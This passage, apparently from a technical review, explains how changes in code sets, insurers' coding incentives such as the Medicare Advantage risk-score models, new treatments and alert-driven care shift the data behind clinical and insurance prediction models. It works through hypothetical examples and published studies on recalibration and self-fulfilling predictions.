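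Insurers can also receive old and new codes at the same time. In its notice for the October 2026 update, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, applies the changes by date of service unless it specifies otherwise. A claim for care in late September therefore carries the old codes even if it reaches the insurer in November. An insurer that chooses its code translation by the date a claim arrives will apply the wrong one to such claims.

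Software that assigns codes automatically can keep retired codes in use. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested language models on SNOMED CT, a detailed clinical vocabulary. On average, 3% to 5% of the codes they produced were inactive, but the share fell below 1% when the models could look codes up. *Laya-IsoToken* (2026) describes a system for hospitals that are starting to use a code set and have no past records in it. Using the official definitions, the system assigned new codes about as well as programs trained on records in those codes. A hospital could in principle run such a system on its old discharge summaries and recover details from the doctors' wording that a translation table can only approximate. It is not known whether risk models built on those codes would stay accurate.

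Researchers have studied the yearly revisions much less than the 2015 switch, so the combined effect of the revisions on outcome models is largely unknown. The children's list suggests that small changes add up. To update it, its maintainers had to compare it with the annual code lists for 2019 to 2023 and have two pediatricians review the candidate codes. On the same records, the number of stays with a transplant marker was 47% higher with the new version than with the old one.

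### The next full revision

The WHO adopted the eleventh revision, ICD-11, in 2019, and countries are introducing it at different speeds. The United States has set no date. The committee that advises the US government on health data unanimously approved two recommendations on ICD-11 at its April meeting (NCVHS, 2024). Skurka, a member of the committee, wrote in a farewell column, *ICD-11*, that nobody in the country knew when American coders would start using it.

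ICD-11 gives every condition a permanent digital identifier. A model could read this identifier instead of the code, so a change in the code's label need not break the model. *ICD-11 and diabetes* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 60 identifiers related to diabetes, about 30 of which are available for statistical reporting. Coders can also combine a main code with extensions for details such as complications. The benefit of the identifiers depends on consistent use, and the paper reports coding inconsistencies and gaps in staff training in the countries that have begun using ICD-11.

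Some conditions will also move to a different chapter. ICD-10 records prediabetes as an abnormal test result in the chapter for symptoms and laboratory findings. ICD-11 gives it a separate entry alongside diabetes and divides it into two types. In a model that groups codes by chapter, fewer patients would have abnormal findings and more would have metabolic disease, even if a hospital tested and treated the same people in the same way. The share of patients with a recorded diagnosis could also rise, because doctors who had left prediabetes as a laboratory value might begin to list it as a disease.

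## Payment rules and the intensity of coding

Codes on claims can change even when nobody revises the code set, because a claim is a request for payment. A specialist who examines a hospital patient at another doctor's request can bill for either a consultation or an ordinary hospital visit, and the choice depends largely on which one the patient's insurer pays for. If the insurer stops paying for consultations, consultation codes disappear from its data, although specialists still see the same patients.

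Payment rules also affect which diagnoses are recorded. Traditional Medicare pays doctors mainly by procedure code, so they gain little from listing every illness a patient has. Private insurers that cover Medicare patients through the Medicare Advantage program have a reason to list more, because risk adjustment pays them more for members with more recorded illnesses. Two equally ill people can therefore have very different records, depending on the coding intensity of their program. A model fitted to patients in one program can predict poorly for patients in the other.

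### From diagnoses to a payment

In 2025, 55% of eligible Medicare patients were in Medicare Advantage, and Medicare will pay the plans a projected $615 billion in 2026. These figures come from MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a yearly review by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. The Medicare agency, CMS, sets the payments with a model that sorts diagnosis codes into hierarchical condition categories (HCCs). If a member has codes from several categories of the same disease, generally only the most severe one counts. In simplified form, the model is a sum:

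predicted cost = d + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here d is the amount for the member's age, sex and other demographic facts. Each x is 1 if a provider recorded a diagnosis from that category in the previous year and 0 if not, and each w is the extra yearly cost that the model assigns to the category. MedPAC gives the example of an 80-year-old man in 2022, for whom d was $6,726. A diagnosis of diabetes without complications added $1,284, for a total of $8,010. If his plan also recorded vascular disease, Medicare paid another $3,620, for a total of $11,630. The 20 most common categories add an average of about $3,400 each.

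A person's risk score is their predicted cost divided by average spending, so a person of average risk has a score of 1.0. Each plan submits a bid, the price at which it would provide the standard Medicare benefits. Medicare multiplies a local benchmark by the plan's average risk score and gives the plan part of the difference between this adjusted benchmark and its bid. The plan spends this rebate mostly on extra benefits that attract members.

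MedPAC illustrates the effect with three imaginary plans that cover the same people at a cost of $900 a month. Plan A has a risk score of 0.97 and a rebate of $15 per member per month. Plan B codes more diagnoses, which raises its score to 1.03 and its rebate to $52. Plan Z codes like plan A but has the highest quality rating, and its rebate is $49, slightly less than plan B's.

CMS estimates the weights from traditional Medicare claims, submitted by doctors who have little reason to record diagnoses, and then uses them to predict costs for members of Medicare Advantage plans, which have a strong reason to record them.

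### Why recorded severity rises

Plans can often tell from their own data which members probably have an illness that nobody has coded this year. A prescription for insulin, for example, suggests diabetes. Some plans send doctors a form that lists the suspected diagnoses and pay them for completing it or for each code they submit. Others give medical groups a fixed share of the plan's revenue, so the groups also earn more when they record more diagnoses. Plans also arrange health assessments in members' homes and review old charts for missing diagnoses.

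Traditional Medicare also creates some incentive to code more intensively, because groups of doctors and hospitals can share in savings measured against their patients' risk scores. But CMS limits how much those scores can grow each year, and only Medicare Advantage uses chart reviews and plan-arranged assessments.

Medicare Advantage plans report some diagnoses much more often than traditional Medicare does. MedPAC cites a study by Kronick and others in which plans reported obesity 96% more often and moderate (stage 3) kidney disease 56% more often. MedPAC had earlier found that the 20% of Medicare Advantage contracts with the highest coding intensity reported angina, a type of chest pain, 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare did.

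Differences in illness probably do not explain the extra codes for obesity and kidney disease among Medicare Advantage members. A study by Oseran and others, which MedPAC also describes, tested this with laboratory data and medical records. After adjustment for age and sex, diabetes was more common among Medicare Advantage members, but obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were not. The study cannot show whether plans report too many cases, doctors in traditional Medicare report too few, or both.

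### What harder coding does to an old model

An invented insurer has 1,000 members. Of these, 100 (10%) carry a certain code, and each costs $5,000 a year more than members without the condition. The insurer's model adds $5,000 for the code. The insurer then starts reviewing charts and finds another 50 members (5%) with a mild form of the condition, who cost only $1,000 more. The true average extra cost of the 150 coded members is now

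(100 × $5,000 + 50 × $1,000) / 150 ≈ $3,667

The old weight overpredicts by about $1,333 for each coded member, or $200,000 in total. Nobody's health or treatment has changed, but a larger share of members now has the code, which changes P(X), and the expected cost for a member with the code has fallen, which is concept shift.

Lowering all predictions by the same percentage corrects the total but not the individual predictions. If a member without the condition costs $10,000 a year, the model predicts $10.75 million for the whole group, which actually costs $10.55 million. A 1.9% cut makes the totals match. But predictions for the 850 uncoded members, which were right before the cut, are now about $186 too low, while those for the coded members are still more than $1,000 too high on average. The error is structural drift, because one weight is wrong, and a uniform cut corrects only level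 drift.

### The across-the-board cut

Medicare's main correction is a cut of this kind. Since 2010, the law has required CMS to reduce all Medicare Advantage risk scores to offset the difference in coding. The cut was 3.41% in each year from 2010 to 2013 and about 4.9% in 2014, and rose to about 5.9% in 2018. CMS may cut more than the legal minimum but has never done so.

For 2026, MedPAC projects that Medicare Advantage risk scores will be about 10% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. The 5.9% cut lowers a score of 1.10 to about 1.04 (1.10 × 0.941), which leaves a difference of about 4%, worth $22 billion. Removing the whole difference would take a cut of 9.3%. MedPAC estimates the total effect of coding differences from 2007 to 2026 at $233 billion.

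The cut is the same for every insurer, but coding intensity varies. Among the ten largest Medicare Advantage organizations in 2024, it ranged from about 8% below traditional Medicare to about 20% above. Organizations covering 16% of members coded less intensively than the cut allows for, so they lost money from it, while the rest kept some of the gain from their extra coding.

To estimate coding intensity, MedPAC compares the risk scores of Medicare Advantage members with those of people in traditional Medicare who have the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and institutional status (whether they live in a nursing home, for example). It assumes that the two groups are equally ill on average and attributes any remaining gap in scores to coding. The estimate is too low if Medicare Advantage members are healthier than this assumes, and too high if they are sicker.

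Others dispute the result. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, which advocates for Medicare Advantage, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts coding intensity at only 1.5% to 2%. If that figure is what remains after the 5.9% cut, it is modestly lower than MedPAC's 4%. If it is the total before the cut, the comparable MedPAC figure is 10%, and the two estimates cannot both be right. According to MedPAC, three recent studies using other methods all produced estimates slightly higher than its own, including one of 18.6% for 2021 based on people who had moved from traditional Medicare to a plan. Their agreement makes a total as low as 2% hard to accept for the years before CMS changed its model.

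Coding causes only part of the overpayment from the model. MedPAC attributes $57 billion of the 2026 overpayment to favorable selection, the tendency of people who join Medicare Advantage to cost less than others with the same risk score, even before a plan does anything. This error would remain if every coding difference were removed.

### From V24 to V28

In 2024 CMS began to replace version 24 of the model (V24) with version 28 (V28). V28 drops some diagnoses that plans had coded much more often than traditional Medicare and limits the weights of others. Angina no longer counts. Diabetes without complications, with acute complications and with chronic complications now all have the same weight, because plans had reported the complicated forms far more often. A plan therefore gains nothing by moving a member between these categories.

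CMS introduced the change gradually. V28 determined a third of each risk score in 2024, two thirds in 2025 and all of it in 2026. MedPAC calculated the 2024 scores under both versions and found a coding intensity of about 18% with V24 and about 9% with V28. This is strong evidence that the formula itself made the difference, because the members and the year were the same. The reduction was generally largest for the organizations that had coded most heavily:

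| Coding intensity under V24 | Share of members | Average change under V28 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% below traditional Medicare | 0.2% | +0.3 |
| 0 to 10% below | 4.8% | −1.6 |
| 0 to 5% above | 9.1% | −7.9 |
| 5 to 10% above | 4.2% | −5.0 |
| 10 to 15% above | 19.3% | −5.5 |
| 15 to 20% above | 30.8% | −8.5 |
| 20 to 25% above | 20.0% | −11.5 |
| More than 25% above | 1.5% | −23.3 |

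Organizations with similar coding intensity under V24 could differ widely under V28. Three had a coding intensity between 14.5% and 14.9% under V24, but 8.6%, 0.5% and 11.8% under V28, presumably because they had relied on different diagnoses.

As V28 came in, MedPAC's estimate of overall coding intensity fell from 17% in 2023 to 14% in 2024, and it projects 12% for 2025 and 10% for 2026. These projections are uncertain. A year earlier, MedPAC had projected 16% for 2025, which it lowered mainly because the first actual V28 scores were lower than expected and coding under V24 had grown by 0.7 points in a year instead of the assumed 1.6. The new projections do not explicitly account for plans shifting their efforts to diagnoses that still raise payments under V28. MedPAC found that coding intensity grew faster in 2015, when CMS was introducing an earlier version that had also dropped some diagnoses.

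V28 probably also loses some information. If patients with acute complications of diabetes cost more than those without, a model with equal weights underpredicts costs for the first group and overpredicts them for the second. CMS accepted that loss to make the weights less sensitive to coding.

The new version could affect other models too. Insurers now have less reason to look for angina, so its code may become rarer in their claims. A hospitalization model that uses angina as a feature could then lose accuracy, even though CMS never intended to affect that model.

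### Does fuller coding improve prediction?

Insurers can argue that "coding intensity" is a misleading term, because a plan that records more of its members' illnesses has a more complete record, which should improve predictions. MedPAC partly accepts this, listing more comprehensive documentation among the causes of the gap, along with fraudulent data.

A second hypothetical example assumes that every added code is correct. Of 1,000 people in traditional Medicare, 200 have a disease that adds $3,000 to a yearly cost of $8,000, but doctors record it for only 100 of them. Those 100 patients cost $11,000 each. The other 900 cost $8,333 on average, because they include the 100 whose disease nobody recorded. A model fitted to these records predicts $8,333 for a patient without the code and $2,667 more for a patient with it.

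A Medicare Advantage plan with 1,000 identical members then records the disease in all 200 members who have it. The model predicts $8.87 million, but the members cost $8.60 million, so it overpredicts by 3.1% even though every code is correct. The base amount already included the costs of unrecorded cases, and the plan receives that amount for every member plus the full weight for each newly coded one. MedPAC describes the same mechanism in the real model, where the costs of unreported diagnoses inflate the other components.

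Refitting solves the problem in this example. A model fitted to the plan's records correctly predicts $8,000 for each person, plus $3,000 for anyone with the disease. It also identifies 100 sick people whose disease was missing from the old records. So the insurers' argument holds only if the model is refitted.

Refitting helps less if the added codes describe milder illness. For the insurer with 150 coded members, the refitted weight of $3,667 corrects the total but is $1,333 too low for each severe case and $2,667 too high for each mild one. Before the chart reviews, the model predicted the cost of severe cases correctly and was only $1,000 too low for each mild one. Because one code now covers two different groups, the sum of squared errors is more than ten times larger after the reviews, even with the best possible weight.

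Real coding is a mixture of the two cases, and the laboratory study does not show the proportions. A direct test would compare the next year's costs of newly coded members with those of members who already had the code. If the two groups cost about the same, the new codes carry the same information as the old ones.

Refitting can also take years. After the switch to ICD-10, the insurance marketplace models assigned the new codes to the old categories and kept the old weights. Nobody had yet recalibrated them when Ellis, Martins and colleagues (2019) described their research plans in *How the Switch from ICD9 to ICD10 Potentially Affects Risk Adjustment Models*. In Medicare, the law keeps the 5.9% cut in place until CMS uses data from Medicare Advantage itself for risk adjustment. Weights fitted to those data would match the plans' average coding, but Medicare would still overpay the plans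 that code most intensively and underpay those that code least intensively.

### Consultations for heart failure patients

Ji and colleagues scanned claims data and found two outcomes whose link to patients' features changed abruptly. They give no cause for either. For the first outcome, a model predicted whether a member would have an inpatient consultation, defined by five billing codes, in the next three months. Among records with heart failure, the share with a consultation fell from 7.5% in 2018 to 1.8% in 2019. Among those with narrowed heart arteries but no angina, it fell from 3.5% to 1.2%, and among all members from 0.52% to 0.35%. Heart failure was about as common in both years, at 0.29% and 0.32% of records.

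The insurer's own notices suggest an explanation. Independence Blue Cross stopped paying for consultation codes for its Medicare Advantage members on 1 August 2018, according to its *Reimbursement position for consultation codes (Medicare Advantage)* (2018). Under the rule, which covered the inpatient codes, 99251 to 99255, doctors had to bill an ordinary hospital visit instead. The insurer kept paying for consultations for commercial members until 15 April 2020.

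The rule explains both when the rate fell and which patients had the largest declines. Predictions made from January to May 2018 covered only months before the rule, and those from August onward only months after it, so the 2018 rate mixes the two. The new rule applied throughout 2019. The largest declines were among people with heart disease, who are more likely to be old enough for Medicare. It is much less plausible that specialists stopped seeing three quarters of these patients within a year. The payment explanation assumes that the data included Medicare Advantage members. Analysts could check it by counting ordinary hospital visits for the same patients, which should have risen in August 2018 as consultations fell.

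The payment rule may also explain why a repair failed. Ji and colleagues multiplied the old model's predictions by 0.23 for members with heart failure and by 0.33 for those with narrowed arteries, to match the new rates. The AUROC on 2019 data fell from 0.741 to 0.712, while a newly fitted model reached 0.760. They suggest that the repair failed because the two diagnoses interact with other features. If the payment rule caused the change, however, the change depended on the member's type of insurance, and the diagnoses were only a proxy for it. The correction would then have lowered the predicted risk of commercial members with heart failure, even though their doctors could still bill consultations.

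Other insurers made the same change on other dates. CMS stopped recognizing the consultation codes in traditional Medicare on 1 January 2010. Cigna planned to deny them from 19 October 2019 (Moore, 2019, *Cigna to stop paying for consultation codes*), and UnitedHealthcare announced that it would stop paying for them in two steps, in June and October 2019 (The Rheumatologist, 2019). A hospital that trains a model on bills to several insurers would therefore see consultations disappear in stages, which could look like a gradual change in care. Office consultations are billed as office visits under the new rules, so a feature that counts office visits would rise at the same time.

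### Nursing care after a nursing facility

The second outcome was nursing care in the next three months, which Ji and colleagues defined by ten codes for services such as nursing at home and a doctor's first visit in a nursing facility. Each year, more than 3,200 records had a discharge from a nursing facility in the past 30 days. The share of these with later nursing care rose from 16% in 2015 to 55% in 2016, too large a jump to be explained by chance. The 2015 model still ranked members almost as well as a new one on 2016 data (an AUROC of 0.931 against 0.944). But if it predicted the 2015 rate for recently discharged members, its estimate was less than a third of their actual risk.

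The increase went well beyond those members. Across all records, the rate rose from 0.35% to 0.89%. Recent discharges made up only 0.04% of records, so their rise of 39 percentage points accounts for about 0.016 points of the 0.54-point increase, or 3%. An insurer's members are unlikely to need two and a half times as much nursing from one year to the next, so a change in billing or in the data is more likely than a change in care.

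Medicare did make one change at the right time. On 1 January 2016, it replaced its code for home nursing visits, G0154, with separate codes for registered nurses (G0299) and licensed practical nurses (G0300), according to *Home Health Billing Clarification for New G-Codes* (2015), a notice from CGS, a company that processes Medicare claims. If the ten codes included the new pair but not the old code, the recorded rate would have jumped with no extra nursing. Ji and colleagues defined their procedure outcomes by searching code names for chosen words, which can catch one code and miss another with a similar meaning. They published their search criteria, so anyone with the code list could check whether this happened.

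The same replacement caused errors in Medicare's own software. CMS found that a rule for calculating an add-on payment still used G0154 to find the date of the first nursing visit, so some home health agencies missed the add-on or received the wrong amount until CMS corrected the rule.

The insurer's notices do not show whether the rise came from care, billing or the choice of codes. Independence Blue Cross' *2016 Provider Publication Cumulative Index* lists new claims requirements for home infusion providers early that year, which may have affected how some nurses' visits appeared in the data, but its billing section lists no change in payment for nursing care.

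### Hospital payments and AI tools

Payment rules for hospitals can alter records in similar ways. Hospitals that receive a fixed amount for each type of stay can often move a patient into a higher-paying group by recording another illness. Some Swiss hospitals switched to a payment system that rewarded fuller coding in the same years that their records became fuller.

Medicare also reduces payments to hospitals with more readmissions than expected from their patients' recorded illnesses. Suppose 160 of a hospital's patients return within 30 days and the model's expected number is 150, a ratio of 1.07. If fuller coding raises the expected number to 165, the ratio falls to 0.97, and the hospital appears to have improved although the same patients came back. A model trained on the fuller records would also have to assign a lower risk to the same diagnosis than before.

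AI tools could raise coding intensity without any change in payment rules. Some draft the doctor's note from audio of the visit, and others search a patient's chart for uncoded diagnoses. Vendors can easily count the extra diagnoses recorded with such a tool, but the count would rise whether the tool captured real illnesses or added marginal ones. A more informative trial would randomly assign the tool to doctors, check the added diagnoses against test results, and compare the newly coded patients' later costs with those of patients who already had the same codes.

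Even a small effect would matter financially. If a tool added one of the common categories to one member in ten, Medicare's payments to a plan would rise by an average of about $340 per member a year before the coding cut. That is about 2% of the $16,242 that MedPAC expects Medicare to pay per member in 2026.

MedPAC's estimate of coding intensity could also miss much of the change. Only Medicare Advantage plans use chart reviews, but doctors may use note-taking tools for every patient. Coding could then rise in traditional Medicare too, and the gap between the two programs could stay near 10% while risk scores rose in both. Weights fitted to older traditional Medicare claims would overpredict costs in both programs until CMS refitted them.

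## New treatments and the effect of acting on the model's own predictions

A better treatment lowers the death rate among patients with the same recorded features, so a model fitted before the treatment existed predicts too many deaths. This is a case of concept shift. It differs from the effect of more intensive coding by an insurer, which changes members' records but not their health. The model can also cause concept shift itself if doctors and nurses treat the patients it flags and prevent some of the deaths it predicts.

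### A drug for one diagnosis

A treatment that cuts every patient's odds of death by the same factor causes only level drift. For example, halving the odds subtracts 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) from every patient's log-odds.

Many new drugs, however, treat a single disease. Suppose that in a hypothetical hospital, 200 of 1,000 patients have a certain diagnosis and a 20% risk of death, and the other 800 have an 8% risk. The model's only feature is the diagnosis, with a weight of 1.06. If a new drug halves deaths among patients with the diagnosis, the correct weight falls to 0.25, but the model has no column for the drug and still uses 1.06.

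| | Risk with the diagnosis | Risk without it | Deaths among 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 8% | 104 |
| What happens with the drug | 10% | 8% | 84 |
| Old model with a corrected intercept | 16.4% | 6.4% | 84 |

As with Medicare's uniform cut to risk scores, correcting the intercept fixes only the total.

The AUROC falls from 0.60 to 0.52 because the diagnosis is now a much weaker predictor of death. A refitted model would also score 0.52, since it would still rank patients with the diagnosis above the rest. The refitting test that Ji and colleagues used on insurance claims would therefore detect no shift here, although the old model predicts twice the actual risk for every patient with the diagnosis. The old model would rank the two groups in the wrong order only if the drug lowered the risk of patients with the diagnosis below 8%.

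Hospitals usually adopt a drug gradually, so the model's error grows as more patients receive it, even if the drug works at once. When half of the patients with the diagnosis receive it, their average risk is 15% and the correct weight for the diagnosis is 0.71. Doctors may also prefer to give it to younger patients, who tolerate it better. Age then predicts risk more strongly among patients with the diagnosis, so the model's weight for age becomes outdated too.

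### Predicted and observed deaths in heart surgery

EuroSCORE, which increasingly overpredicted deaths in Britain and Ireland, is the best-known case of a model that lost accuracy because care improved. Its developers used data from 128 centers in 8 European countries, according to *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*. Its features describe the patient (age, sex and other illnesses), the heart (such as a recent heart attack) and the operation.

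The growing gap between predicted and observed deaths gives a rough estimate of how far risk fell for patients with the same recorded features. If EuroSCORE had overestimated deaths by the same proportion in 2011 as in 2001, its average prediction of 7.6% would have meant an actual death rate of about 5.6% (7.6 × 4.1/5.6). The actual rate was half that, 2.8%. Van Calster and colleagues report that the AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 over the same decade, with no systematic decline.

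Better care probably explains much of the fall, but the figures can't prove it. Fuller recording of patients' other illnesses would also have raised the predicted risk without raising the number of deaths. The patients may also have differed in ways that the score does not measure. *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, a later national series covering 15 years, found that in-hospital deaths among patients in their eighties halved, to 4.4% in the last year, while their average EuroSCORE stayed high. The paper credits better anesthesia and care around the operation, and adds that patients of a given age may have become fitter. If so, an 80-year-old with the same recorded features would have a lower risk even if care had not changed.

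According to *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine*, the original score overestimated deaths most in high-risk patients. This pattern could come from drift in either the weights or the level. A treatment that halves everyone's odds of death changes only the level, but it lowers a 2% risk to 1% and a 40% risk to 25%. The old model's prediction is then 1 percentage point too high for the first patient and 15 points too high for the second.

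Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* that EuroSCORE II appeared in 2012, some 13 years after the original. A third version has only recently followed. They also note that even a new model is already slightly out of date when the outcome rate is changing, because a model fitted to five years of data matches the middle of that period. The British death rate after heart surgery fell by about 0.13 percentage points a year. At that rate, a model fitted to the five years up to 2011 would have overpredicted deaths by about 12% when it was finished.

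### An intensive care registry with fixed definitions

Liberski and colleagues analyzed an intensive care registry from the Polish region of Silesia whose variable definitions stayed the same from 2010 to 2020. A new code set or a renamed field therefore can't explain why the link between a feature and death changed. At the end of each stay, the attending physician filled in a form that consisted mostly of standard categories. Physicians' recording habits could still have changed, as the steep rise in recorded high blood pressure suggests, and nobody routinely checked the entries against the medical records.

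Liberski and colleagues tested 48 characteristics, such as age, earlier illnesses, the reason for admission and the patient's state on arrival. They split the 25,344 admissions by date into five equal groups and fitted two logistic regressions for each characteristic. The first gave the characteristic the same weight in all five periods, and the second let the weight vary. They used a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the second fitted better than chance would explain. After a correction for running 48 tests, the link with death differed between periods for 22 characteristics.

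Of these 22 links, 21 moved up and down, and only the link for cancer moved in one direction throughout. Its odds ratio, which compares the odds of death with and without the condition, fell from 0.96 to 0.46. The researchers divided up time in four ways, which affected the result somewhat, and 11 characteristics changed significantly under all four.

The cancer result may reflect better treatment, since other studies have found that critically ill cancer patients now survive more often. But it may also reflect a change in which units the patients came from. The region's specialist cancer unit contributed more admissions over the years, and the share of patients with cancer rose from 4.7% to 13.5%. When Liberski and colleagues allowed for differences between units, the change in cancer's link with death was no longer statistically significant. They say they can't separate the two explanations.

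The same adjustment left 12 characteristics with a significant change. Six of these still changed significantly after adjustment for the patients' other recorded characteristics: high blood pressure, infection, severe sepsis, cardiac arrest, circulatory failure on arrival, and disturbed consciousness on arrival. Four of the six also changed significantly in the ten units that took part throughout. Even these changes may reflect differences in severity that the registry did not capture, because it had no consistent physiological severity score.

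Better care can also raise a diagnosis's weight in a model, as happened with cardiac arrest. Its odds ratio rose from 2.58 to 4.00, while the share of patients admitted for it fell from 27.1% to 19.9%. Liberski and colleagues think that the easiest patients to save increasingly recovered without intensive care or were admitted under another category. The remaining cardiac arrest patients would then have been sicker on average, even though treatment had not become worse.

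These changes had little effect on how well the fitted model ranked patients by risk. In four tests on later patients, its AUROC ranged from 0.752 to 0.795 and averaged 0.772, compared with 0.769 on the data used for fitting. Only the overall level of its predictions became inaccurate, and in the last period it predicted about 200 more deaths than occurred among 5,069 patients.

That gap calls for some caution because, in the last period, 756 records from two units had an outcome code whose meaning the researchers could not confirm. They counted these patients as survivors, and the gap would disappear if about 200 of them had died. This is unlikely, since other fields list all of them as discharged in good condition. But a change that depends so much on two units is weak evidence about treatment across a region, and the analysis did not measure treatment.

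*Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2013) let the feature weights of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts the risk of death after heart surgery, change over time, using more than 300,000 operations in England and Wales from 2001 to 2011. The intercept fell steadily, as in level drift. The weights for the urgency of the operation and for a tear in the heart's inner wall after a heart attack stayed fairly stable. But poor function of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, and surgery on the aorta in the chest came to add less risk than in the fixed model.

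Correcting only the intercept would therefore have left predictions too high for patients with those two risk factors. When regulators use the model to compare hospitals, a hospital that performed many aortic operations would have appeared to save more patients than expected, partly because the model's predictions were out of date.

### When staff act on the prediction

In 2019, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned that prognostic models would be "victims of their own success". In Jenkins and colleagues' summary of the argument, using a model changes the data and therefore the model's measured performance, so without surveillance it loses effectiveness and can become hazardous.

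*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that predicts which patients with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. A patient gets a high score, staff give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays at a safe level. The record now contains a high prediction and no event, as it would after a false alarm.

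This can be misleading, as in the invented example of a hospital that flags 200 of its 1,000 patients and where the other 800 have a 5% risk of death.

| Response to the alerts | Deaths among the 200 flagged | All deaths | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 (30%) | 100 | 0.72 |
| Staff act on one alert in five and prevent a third of those deaths | 56 (28%) | 96 | 0.71 |
| Staff act on every alert and prevent a third of the deaths | 40 (20%) | 80 | 0.66 |
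| Staff act on every alert and bring the risk down to 5% | 10 (5%) | 50 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the alerts save 50 lives and the model appears to do no better than guessing. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* makes the general point that the more a model improves patients' outcomes, the more biased the estimates of its accuracy become. The problem also exists outside hospitals. The paper's example is a model that predicts HIV infection so that doctors can offer preventive drugs, which then stop the infections the model predicted.

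A predicted risk can describe a patient's chance of a bad outcome either with or without the extra care that the prediction prompts. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) describes a sepsis warning system called TREWS, which estimates a patient's chance of septic shock with standard care and no additional intervention. An estimate of 30% can be correct even if only 5% of such patients go into shock after staff respond. The hospital's records can't confirm the estimate, because they don't show what would have happened to the same patients without the response.

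Alerts can change a model's inputs as well as its outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues note that introducing a model may lead staff to measure its features more carefully. That is good for patients, but the model's weights were fitted to less careful measurements and may no longer suit the new data.

### Refitting on patients whom the model helped

Refitting is the usual way to fix an outdated model, but it can do harm when staff act on the model's predictions. Suppose the invented hospital gives extra care after every alert, prevents a third of the deaths and then refits the model on the new records. Patients whose predicted risk would have been 30% now get a prediction of 20%, which is below the 25% alert threshold. The new model flags nobody, so staff stop giving the extra care, and 20 more patients die the following year.

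*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023) simulated this kind of problem with 130,000 intensive care admissions from Mount Sinai in New York and the Boston hospital. The researchers assumed various levels of staff compliance and treatment success, changed the recorded outcomes accordingly, and trained or retrained the models on the altered records. They set each model to flag 90% of the patients with the outcome and measured its specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom it did not flag.

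One study tested three situations. A model for predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after it was put to use and retrained once. When a model for acute kidney injury was already in use, it lowered the specificity of a new model for predicting death by 8% to 15%. When both models ran at once, each lowered the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

As an example of the first loss, a model with a specificity of 80% wrongly flags 180 of a unit's 900 survivors. A 9% relative loss in specificity raises that to about 245, and a 39% loss raises it to about 460. One likely reason for the loss is that the retrained model has learned from high-risk patients who survived because staff treated them. It gives lower scores to similar patients, so it needs a lower threshold to catch 90% of the deaths, and that threshold also flags more survivors.

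The kidney model affects the death model in a similar way. Severe kidney injury can lead to death, so preventing it weakens the link between early signs of kidney trouble and death in the records. A team that later built a death model without knowing about the kidney alerts would underestimate the danger of those signs. This matters in practice for hospitals that buy several models from one vendor.

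ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the researchers advise simulating the updating plan at each hospital in advance and recording when a prediction influenced a decision. The researchers' simulation can't show how large the effect is in practice, because nobody knows beforehand how often staff will follow a model or how well their response will work. It covered only yes-or-no predictions made from tables of intensive care data.

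### Predictions that make themselves true

Alerts usually bring extra care, but some models guide doctors toward withholding treatment, which can make a prediction come true. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant, so they no longer receive ECMO, and they die. After refitting, the model predicts a 0% chance for the next such patients. Better ECMO technology might have saved some of them, but the hospital's records would not show this because none of them received it.

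van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this happens. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once doctors use it, and harmful if some group of patients then does worse than before. Their main example concerns radiotherapy to relieve symptoms in patients with terminal cancer. A hospital wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model relies on the growth rate of the tumor, and patients with slow-growing tumors live longer. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited.

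In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumors, and 70 of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 100 have fast-growing tumors, and 50 of them survive six months with radiotherapy but only 30 without it. While everyone gets radiotherapy, the model's AUROC for survival is 0.60. When the hospital follows the model and stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumors, 20 more patients die within six months, but the AUROC rises to 0.70.

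The AUROC rises because the gap between the two groups has widened. In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues study, a yes-or-no feature divides the patients into two groups, and before the model doctors treated either everyone or no one. The model therefore changes treatment for only one group. Knowing which group that is, and whether the gap grew or shrank, is enough to tell whether the change helped:

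| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good expected outcome | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good expected outcome | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The sepsis alert belongs in the bottom row. Staff start to give high-risk patients extra care, and if the care works, the AUROC falls. A quality team that then withdrew the model because of its lower score would be removing an alert that helped patients.

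Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors begin to use it, using it has not changed outcomes. If the model changes a group's treatment and the treatment affects that group, the group's outcome rate changes and the old prediction no longer matches it. Perfect calibration afterward therefore means that treatment stayed the same, or changed only for patients on whom it had no effect. The radiotherapy model is miscalibrated once in use, since it predicts 120 survivors and 100 survive, but checking only the AUROC would miss the harm.

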